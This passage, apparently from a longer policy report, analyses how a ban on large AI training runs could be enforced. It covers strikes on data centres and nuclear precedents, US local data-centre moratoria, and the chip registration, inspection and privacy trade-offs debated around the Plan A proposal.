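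The case also supports the claim that data centres are hard to defend, since a military power much weaker than the United States put facilities of the world's largest cloud company out of use for months. The UAE has since considered building underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If other countries build underground, their data centres will be harder to attack, but the costs that Hendrycks and colleagues describe should discourage most of them from burying very large sites.

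Some of the harm fell on civilians. Kahn (2026) reports that outages affected banking and payments, though it was unclear at first whether the damage to Amazon's data centres had caused the problems at several large UAE banks. An attack on a cluster used only for training would do less harm to civilians. But most big data centres also run ordinary services, and a state that feared a strike might deliberately put a hospital's servers in the same building as its training cluster.

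### Reactors and enrichment plants

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a successful preventive strike. Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor before it was fuelled, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Yudkowsky cites the attack as a precedent and argues that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued nearly the opposite, that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000, though former colleagues have questioned his reliability. The new programme relied mainly on enriching uranium, which did not require a reactor.

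Iraq also hid the programme well. When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991, their target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to a study of the air campaign commissioned by the US Air Force. The inspectors could search the country because Iraq had lost the war, and they dismantled what the bombing had missed. Iraq never restarted the programme. This history gives some support to both sides of the Osirak debate, but the inspectors achieved more than either bombing campaign.

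Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later.

| Who made the assessment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| President Trump, June | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked first assessment, June | Delay of a few months |
| Director of the CIA, June | Key sites would take years to rebuild |
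| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, June | Some enrichment could restart within months |
| US Defense Department, July | Delay of one to two years |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A country may take years to rebuild its main plant but only months to start enriching uranium on a small scale elsewhere. The officials also had political reasons to describe the result as a success or a failure, and the leaked assessment was early and made with low confidence.

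The strikes made it harder to know what nuclear material Iran still had. The International Atomic Energy Agency later estimated that Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. After the strikes its inspectors could not confirm where that material was, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Less than nine months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The strikes had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, whatever part the programme played in the decision to go to war.

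### How much time a strike would gain

AI chips are harder to replace than most nuclear equipment. Iran builds its own centrifuges, but only a few countries can make advanced AI chips, and the coalition enforcing a ban would control most of the supply. A state that lost 100,000 chips would have to smuggle in replacements. CNAS estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. At that rate, replacing the lost chips would take about nine months, but it should take much longer under a ban that tracked every new chip.

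Algorithmic progress would meanwhile make the surviving chips more useful. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of a country's chips, the remaining tenth could do the work of the original stock after between seven months and two years, at the rates of progress used earlier. The attacker would then have to strike again, probably at smaller and better hidden sites.

These estimates are fairly encouraging for a strike on a small country that imports its chips and has one large cluster. Such a country is also the most likely to give in to sanctions, so the coalition would seldom need to attack it. A strike on China would be harder. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Destroying nine-tenths of them would require attacks on many sites in a country with nuclear weapons, and would still leave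 200,000, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. China also has factories that could make more chips.

China could also respond in kind. Iran retaliated partly by hitting an American company's property in countries that had not launched the attack. The states enforcing a ban would have far more to lose in such an exchange, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, in large data centres that are easy to find on satellite images.

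## Local opposition to data centres

Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new data centres by October 2026, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Most residents behind these measures were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and few were trying to stop AI training. But they won restrictions from councils, governors and voters, so their record is a good guide to what citizens can close without a national law.

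### How the moratoria spread

Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported at the end of June that US communities had passed more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centres since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. By early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). The totals are rough because some trackers count zoning rules and permanent bans along with temporary pauses.

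The measures vary within Indiana, where at least 50 of the 92 counties restrict data centres, according to WBAA's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Of these, 32 have passed moratoria, 14 have passed regulations and four do not permit data centres. Marion County's moratorium lasts until the end of 2027, while DeKalb County's expired in October after six months. Some counties have replaced a temporary pause with permanent rules, and Marshall County has made its ban permanent.

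Voters strongly supported restrictions on data centres in the November elections. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 47 local votes on the issue in 2026, and voters chose tighter controls in 46 of them, according to Head Topics' *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). City councils have been more divided. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day one by seven votes to five.

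### New York and Texas

Two large states have gone further than their towns, and Congress has a bill that would cover the whole country.

| Measure | What it stops | Which sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York governor's order, July | State environmental permits | Above 50 MW, except hospitals, research centres and education | In force for up to a year |
| New York legislature's bill, June | New data centres, for a year | 20 MW and above | Awaiting the governor's decision |
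| Texas grid pause, August | Approval to start drawing power | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | Apparently still in force |
| Texas permit pause, September | State environmental permits | Data centre projects | Ended in mid-November |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building and upgrading | AI data centres nationwide | Not passed |

On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York issued the first statewide pause on large data centres. She wanted time to write rules protecting the environment and electricity customers (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). The pause will end early if officials finish those rules (CBS News, *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). It probably affects a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*,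 2026).

The order's threshold would be far too high for a training ban. A site just under 50 megawatts could run about 50,000 H100s, which would reach the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. The legislature's stricter bill would cover sites of 20 megawatts, which could reach the limit in two weeks. Technology companies strongly oppose that bill. By 23 November Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

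Texas paused data centre approvals twice, and news reports often confuse the two pauses. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded the same day by halting approvals for large sites to start drawing power. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished the audit.

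Texas has ended its permit pause on data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, which found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had also lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due by 10 December. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reported in November that the state was approving projects again, but the figure of 1,800 exaggerates what Texas had frozen because it counts every request in ERCOT's queue. Those requests total 474 gigawatts, about five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once, and many of the projects will never be built.

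The permit pause also shows how a government can fail to carry out its own order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after Abbott's letter. The commission insisted it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). Some of the approvals had come from an automated filing system that nobody had switched off. The commission suspended those permits, shut the system down and made applicants file on paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (La Nación). A training ban that relied on permits would need somebody to check for this kind of lapse from the first day.

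Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed stricter laws. His office let permits resume ten days later, and developers hurried to get theirs before she takes office in January. SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. A governor who can impose a pause by letter can also end it by letter, and promising a future pause gives companies a reason to build before it starts.

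### How much building the moratoria have delayed

Local opposition has delayed very little construction so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the moratoria with records of thousands of projects and found only three that were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The three total 2.3 gigawatts, including 0.8 delayed by New York's pause. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts of American data centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, which is more than twice the 2026 figure.

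Most moratoria stop a council from accepting new applications but do not cancel existing approvals, and 22 of the 38 gigawatts are already under construction. A six-month pause may also expire before a developer needs the next approval. Some projects are outside the area covered. Brownsville, Texas, removed the land for SpaceX's data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium does not apply there. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they affect almost no planned capacity.

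The estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause and comes from a firm that sells forecasts to the industry. But its method is more reliable than adding up every announced but unbuilt project. SemiAnalysis warns that most projects waiting for grid connections are highly speculative, often lack financing or equipment, and would probably have been late anyway.

Opponents have also stopped some projects. Amazon abandoned four planned data centres in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and the land will be used for housing. The moratoria might also discourage companies from proposing new ones, which a study of existing projects would not capture.

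### From zoning to blockades

Citizens have several ways to obstruct a data centre, and nearly all of them work best before it opens.

| Method | Effect on new building | Effect on training at existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Can prevent it in one town or county | Almost none |
| Permits | Can prevent or delay it across a state | Small, unless the site needs a new permit |
| Utility approvals | Can delay it, unless the site has its own power | Almost none once the site is connected |
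| Lawsuits | Can cancel an approval | Possible if the site is breaking a law |
| Refusal by workers | Large if most builders refuse | Large only if the operators refuse |
| Blockades | Hours or days of delay | Almost none |

Residents can influence zoning more easily than any other power, because they elect the councils that decide how people may use land. Groton, Connecticut, paused new data centres for a year and then banned any larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. At the density assumed earlier, a building that size would hold about 6,000 AI chips, so this is one of the few local limits strict enough to keep out a cluster of 10,000. But American zoning law normally lets existing businesses continue when the rules change, so even a very strict town could seldom use it to close a working data centre.

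Large data centres need permits for their generators' air pollution and for water running off the construction site. An existing site may also need a permit when it adds generators. In 2025 the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for running gas turbines without permits at its data centre in Memphis, where it trains its models. The county then granted a permit for 15 turbines, and training continued. Pollution law can require an owner to install cleaner equipment, but it does not limit the size of a training run once the equipment complies.

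Electricity companies can hold up many projects at once. AEP Ohio refused new data centre connections until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. Water companies can do the same. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a utility that stopped offering water and sewer service to new data centres at the request of the towns that own it. Developers can avoid a grid pause by building their own power stations, as some in Texas are doing. To close sites that are already connected, citizens would need officials to use the uncertain shutdown powers described earlier.

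Lawsuits can help both opponents and developers of data centres. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not given the public proper notice. Developers can make similar procedural arguments against a moratorium, for instance that a council passed it by resolution when the law required an ordinance. The Legal 500's lawyers think a permanent local ban on data centres would almost certainly be illegal, which is why most councils choose temporary pauses. However, state laws differ, and courts have decided few cases.

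Construction workers could stop a project by refusing to build it. The best precedent is from Australia, where a builders' union in New South Wales refused to work on more than 40 developments in the early 1970s, mostly to protect parks and old buildings. These "green bans" saved a number of sites before the union's national leaders took over the branch in 1975 and ended most of the bans. American building unions have so far supported construction. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union attacked New York's pause because it "kills good-paying union jobs". Workers in chip factories also depend on AI for their pay, so neither group is likely to refuse to work unless someone offers them other jobs.

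Members of Stop AI, a small Californian group that wants advanced AI banned, blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times in 2024 and 2025. Police arrested some of them, and prosecutors charged several with minor offences. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at an event to hand Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena. The defendants hoped to persuade a jury that the danger from AI had made their actions necessary, but American courts seldom accept this defence from protesters, partly because protesters usually have legal alternatives. Even an acquittal would not oblige the police to allow further blockades. The blockades also had no visible effect on training, since OpenAI's models run in data centres far from its offices.

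### Arrests and violence

Police have also arrested people who were doing little more than speaking at public meetings. In December 2025 officers in Port Washington, Wisconsin, arrested three people at a council meeting about a large data centre. In February 2026 police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested a farmer who slightly exceeded his three-minute limit while speaking against another project. Such arrests attract news coverage and probably win the opponents more sympathy than the speeches would have.

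There have been a few violent attacks. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note reading "No data centers". A few days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack. The man accused of the second had joined PauseAI's public chat server, and the group condemned the attack.

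Two attacks are very few for a movement active in hundreds of communities, but they could still harm its peaceful majority if councils restricted public meetings or police began to treat opponents of data centres as a security threat. Such attacks would also do nothing to enforce a ban, because an executive or council member can be replaced without interrupting a training run.

### A national moratorium and the case against it

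Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a nationwide moratorium. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It would cover any site used for AI "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. The bill is separate from the Sanders–Casar bill, which would limit training itself.

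Existing data centres could keep training models under the bill, but its ban on upgrading would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with better ones. Most local moratoria allow such replacements. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and let communities reject new data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

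Neither chamber has passed the bill. Some Republicans are moving closer to its position, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a national moratorium in November after his party's heavy election losses, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums. Many other critics in Congress only want developers to pay for their own electricity and power lines, which would make data centres more expensive but not stop them.

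Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence oppose a data centre moratorium. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI argue that companies would keep using their existing data centres and spend the money saved on better algorithms. They point out that training a model equal to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. They add that companies could build abroad and that Chinese developers would carry on. They therefore call a US-only moratorium "unilateral disarmament" and propose international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

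They are right about existing data centres, as the earlier sections show. The fall in the GPT-2 example, from $43,000 to $73 over seven years, is only a factor of about 2.5 a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of it. That is slower than the low estimate of algorithmic progress used earlier, but a freeze on new chips would still lose much of its effect within a few years.

Their point about moving abroad is weaker against Sanders's bill, which would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. An American company could not simply ship its new chips to the United Arab Emirates. Read literally, the bill would leave Nvidia with almost no buyers for its AI chips, which would nearly halt their production. But the worry about acting alone is still serious, because smugglers would have even more to gain than they do now and China could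 still use its own chips.

### Whether projects move abroad

The clearest examples of relocation are within the United States. According to the AI Now Institute, when residents of Memphis resisted a data centre, the developer moved the project across the state line to Mississippi, where the same people would breathe its pollution. Tech:NYC, which represents Google, Meta and other companies, warned that New York's pause would send investment elsewhere. Archie Hall of *The Economist*, who visited Michigan and Ohio, guessed that the moratoria would affect where companies build more than whether they build.

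There is much less evidence that local opposition has pushed projects overseas. India is a popular example, but nearly all the American moratoria came after Google announced a $15 billion AI centre there in October 2025 and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion two months later, so the moratoria cannot have caused those decisions. India also has cheap labour, a huge number of potential customers and a government eager for investment. With 38 gigawatts due in the United States in 2027, few companies need to leave yet.

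A strict national moratorium would stop companies from building anywhere in the United States, so they would immediately look for sites abroad, much as China's Bitcoin miners did in 2021. The export controls in the Sanders bill would then matter more than the moratorium itself.

### What opponents of data centres want

A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* gives the same figure for opposition to building data centres at all. These are different questions, because someone who objects to a data centre near their house may be content to use AI that runs in another state.

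In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners in Common Dreams. In the same poll, 79 per cent of voters thought safety was more important than innovation in AI. This suggests some support for regulation in general, but respondents did not have to give anything up to say so, and the question did not mention a ban.

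Support for a training ban is harder to measure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a survey in which 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. This is probably the large poll that comes closest to measuring support for a training ban, but it did not cover a compute threshold or what people would give up to enforce one.

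Local campaigns' demands also suggest that many opponents would settle for much less than a ban. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide moratorium but would lift it for projects that do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals. A quiet data centre with its own clean power could meet those conditions and still train a model of any size. If developers meet local demands, supporters of a training ban could lose many of their current allies.

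Neither kind of poll measures who would comply with a training ban. Most people would only have to do without newer models. Executives and engineers at a few dozen companies would have to stop the training, and some of them already want to. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A few hundred engineers willing to stop work on a forbidden training run, or to report one, could do more to enforce a ban than millions of voters who oppose local data centres.

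## How much surveillance a lasting ban would need

A government enforcing a training ban would need registers, inspections and a way to search for undeclared chips, because it could not rely only on engineers coming forward. Critics say this would amount to a global police state, while supporters compare it to the rules for drug factories. The two sides argued about this in detail in the summer of 2026, over a proposal called Plan A.

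### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A in July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, then let companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raised together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the most gifted people, and superintelligence would follow around 2040. Although Plan A is not a ban, its rules for chips resemble those in the draft treaty, so the dispute over how intrusive those rules are is also relevant to a ban.

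| Who | What Plan A would require |
|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register and admit inspectors |
| Buyers of AI chips | Register, admit inspectors, and get permission before reselling |
| Data centres with AI chips | Register, admit inspectors, resist cyberattacks, and eventually use chips that either the US or China can halt at any time |
| Data centres that train models | Publish basic facts such as the size of training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run |
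| AI companies | Publish the research behind their models, and train no new open-weight (freely downloadable) models after 2030 |
| Makers of phones and computers | Nothing at first, but production caps or redesigned chips if output heads towards twice today's level |

These requirements come from Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He contributed some of the plan's text but is not a listed author. His *Introducing Plan A*, on the same blog, describes two further measures. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres and audit each other's centres. Later they would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, which all the parties would monitor heavily. The zones are meant to deal with explosive economic growth and new weapons, so a ban that kept AI near its present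 level should not need them.

### The comparison with prescription drugs

Alexander mainly argues that governments already regulate other industries this way. American factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must record each sale in a database that doctors can read. These rules irritate doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they hardly affect anyone else. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about average to among the most heavily regulated.

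He contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids without warning and sniffer dogs at airports. A training ban would probably involve both approaches, with companies that hold legal chips filling in forms, as pharmacies do, while police search for hidden clusters. Officials consider the Xanax rules a success even though some pills reach illegal buyers. A training ban could fail because of one missing cluster of 10,000 chips, so officials would be under more pressure to search aggressively, although far fewer people want 10,000 AI chips than want cocaine.

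A ban would require a more thorough search for hidden chips than Plan A would. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be about 300,000, enough for three clusters of the largest size. Legal projects would keep improving under Plan A and stay ahead of the secret one, whereas a ban would hold the best legal models at a fixed level for a secret developer to overtake.

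Expecting the authorities to find even 98.5 per cent of computing power may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled to China is twice the remaining 1.5 per cent, so they would have to find at least half of the smuggled computing power, which would be very hard without the Chinese government's help.

Alexander also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. His bank, for example, has a record of where he buys a sandwich. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, and about a dozen of its employees had debated whether to tell the police. Alexander adds that in January the Trump administration began requiring chip makers to check their customers and their customers' customers, and nobody called it dystopian. But by his own account those rules were part of a scheme for selling certain chips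 to China, so they are a weak precedent for registering every large chip owner at home. One of his readers also pointed out that existing surveillance is a poor argument for more of it.

### Access to what people ask AI systems

The strongest criticism of Plan A is about data centres that stay open. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on a forum for AI safety, argues that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. Devices on the fibre-optic cables would let inspectors read the traffic unencrypted. In Plan A's forecast, most of the economy runs on AI, so the critique compares this access to giving the government every file on everyone's computer.

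Plan A promises some privacy through "zero data retention", which means that an AI company does not store its customers' requests. According to the critique, the plan limits this to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide. It allows another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version of the promise, and 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances, about 0.1% of its AI computing would have either kind of protection. The plan has elaborate mechanisms to stop governments from leaving the agreement, but none to stop a government from quietly dropping the privacy promise.

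One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A would still work if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more computing under zero data retention. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative in the document except Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development. Another participant answered that any government able to carry out Plan A would have good reason to drop its privacy protections. The author's reply shows that controlling chips does not require such weak privacy terms, but it doesn't offer citizens a way to insist on stronger ones.

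A training ban should need less access than Plan A, as long as existing models are not dangerous. Inspectors would have to know whether the chips were training a model, but would not usually need to know what customers had asked. The main exception is when inspectors rerun a sample of the operator's work to confirm it was inference, because the sample would contain customers' real requests.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to limit that exposure. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre would compute a hash of the data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered and that can't practically be used to reconstruct the data. Inspectors would keep only these codes. To check a given period, they could demand the original data, which the operator would send to a separate facility designed to test it without revealing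 it. This would expose much less than a permanent government copy of all traffic, provided both countries trusted the facility.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, describes a privacy-preserving system that could be added to existing data centres. It does not cover data centres that inspectors do not know about, though it describes them as a very important problem. Better privacy at known sites therefore does not reduce the searching needed elsewhere.

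### Home computers

Alexander says that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on such devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised AI chips.

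Some readers of Astral Codex Ten worry more about losing access to powerful home machines. One had built a computer cheaply from old server parts in 2016 and feared that a ban would prevent such projects by restricting second-hand AI chips. High prices might stop him before enforcement did, since old AI chips would remain scarce and probably expensive if governments halted production.

Other readers objected to redesigning consumer chips. Training a model and drawing a video game both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so a chip made bad at training might also be bad at games. They also expected manufacturers to design chips just below any legal limit, and officials to respond by lowering it. Defenders replied that AI chips are much more specialised than gaming cards. One reader found that renting out his gaming card for AI training would earn only a few dollars a month, barely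 more than the cost of the electricity, which suggests that home hardware has little value for training today.

Redesigning chips to limit their use has a discouraging precedent. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that gamers could buy them. Programmers had fully defeated the limit by May 2022. A government could demand a stronger limit, but card owners would have the same reason to remove it.

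Yudkowsky and Soares concede that private owners would lose some freedom. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes banning research and making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few people today. They would rather set the limit too low and hamper some interesting projects than set it too high and risk killing everyone.

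### The fear of a police state

Some critics think enforcement could not stop at AI chips. In *AI doomers will doom us*, a response to Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium, Haldar argues that inspectors would have to look into every data centre and that chips would have to report forbidden work. Because somebody could also train a model on ordinary processors, he says, governments would have to monitor all computation and end encryption. They would also watch every chip factory and look for unusual electricity use. He expects such an authority to declare other technologies dangerous too.

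Haldar exaggerates how far a ban would currently have to go. Ordinary processors are so slow at training that governments can ignore them for now, and inspecting a factory does not require reading private messages. His fear that the authority would expand is harder to answer, because police would find the power to inspect computers useful for many other purposes. A law could limit inspectors to searching for AI chips and forbid them to pass on anything else they saw, but a later government could repeal it.

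He prefers self-regulation, and cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. He says they did this without involving regulators, but the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on the conference's recommendations in 1976, and laboratories had to follow them to get its funding.

Haldar complains that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, never discusses individual liberty. Bostrom did write about surveillance in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home from common materials. Ordinary policing would fail to prevent catastrophe,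 because a few people among billions would use the weapon and each could kill millions.

Bostrom argues that a society facing such an invention might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a scenario in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend introducing this now, and he warns that it could help a tyrant.

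His argument for pervasive surveillance applies only when individuals can cause a catastrophe with things they can easily get. As long as a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips, governments mainly have to watch a few companies and each other. If a few gaming cards were ever enough, the situation would be much closer to his example.

### When the same model needs fewer chips

Algorithmic progress could cause that situation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If better methods divide the computation needed by *r* each year, the requirement falls to 10²⁴ FLOP after log(100) / log(*r*) years. That is 4.2 years if *r* is 3, the low estimate that Barnett cites, and 1.1 years if *r* is 60, the high estimate.

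| FLOP needed for the same model | Years from now, at 3-fold a year | Years from now, at 60-fold a year | H100s needed to train it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| 10²³ | 6.3 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10²² | 8.4 | 2.2 | 10 |

By the third row, the cluster is well below the size that satellites can reliably find. By the last row, it would fit in two ordinary AI servers and be legal to own without monitoring under the draft treaty. The authorities would have to lower both the compute threshold and the number of chips people may keep unmonitored. To preserve the draft's safety margin after a hundredfold improvement, they would have to cut its limit of 16 H100s to 0.16. That is roughly the power of a high-end gaming card, so the law would cover millions of homes.

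Nobody knows whether progress could continue this far, and a ban would probably slow it. If the computation needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, a hundredfold reduction would take about 25 years. So how long governments could leave home computers alone depends heavily on how well they could slow research.

Plan A avoids much of this problem because it is temporary. Alexander thinks that modest measures could slow the progress of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it completely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slowing the whole economy. He prefers to finish within a decade or two, but the agreement may not survive that long. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the plan's own estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander's comparison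 with drug regulation is therefore a much better defence of a ten-year agreement than of a ban meant to last for generations.

### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training could make wider surveillance necessary sooner, because it would let people combine clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Sixty-three sets of 16 H100s contain about 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if the slow connections between the sets caused no delay. In practice there would be some delay, and the small scale of past decentralised runs suggests that the problem is not urgent.

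Barnett considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft treaty would. They could also lower the number of chips that owners may keep without inspection, but then many more small owners would have to register. Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that suggest a shared training run, though he thinks a competent developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for such runs directly.

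The memory limit would be the least intrusive of these, since officials could enforce it when the hardware is sold. Monitoring by internet providers would affect the most people, because a provider cannot look for unusual traffic without examining everyone's. The provider could record only how much data each customer sends and where, without reading the contents, but such records still reveal a lot about people's lives. Governments should not start with a measure like this while distributed training remains far behind ordinary training.

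### Restricting research

A ban on research could keep the number of chips needed to train advanced AI high, but it would mean monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting dangerous research by law and verifying compliance in several ways. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so rival governments might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret programme.

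This surveillance would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Governments might also keep inspectors out of their own classified programmes. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can track ideas. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

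Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but it would require companies to publish their ideas. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant instead proposed limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to pass that knowledge on. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm.

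Secrecy would slow researchers who depend on each other's results, but it would also hide the authorities' mistakes. The United States has tried similar secrecy with nuclear weapons. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information. An improvement in training methods may take only a few pages to explain, so one leak could undo years of restrictions.

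Governments could start by forbidding companies to fund research into more efficient training, while leaving university teaching and published work alone. This would affect far fewer people than a ban on publication, and officials could check much of the compliance from company accounts. It would not stop an independent researcher from finding a better method with a small computer. One of the main disagreements in these debates is whether such a person could make a large advance without thousands of chips for experiments.

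### Models that already exist

If somebody had already trained a dangerous model, the authorities would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. They would still have to do so after destroying the original, because nobody can currently prove that every copy is gone. Barnett explains that developers routinely make many copies during training, on different chips and at successive stages. Secure logs could record the authorised copies, but a developer might still extract the weights from its own hardware.

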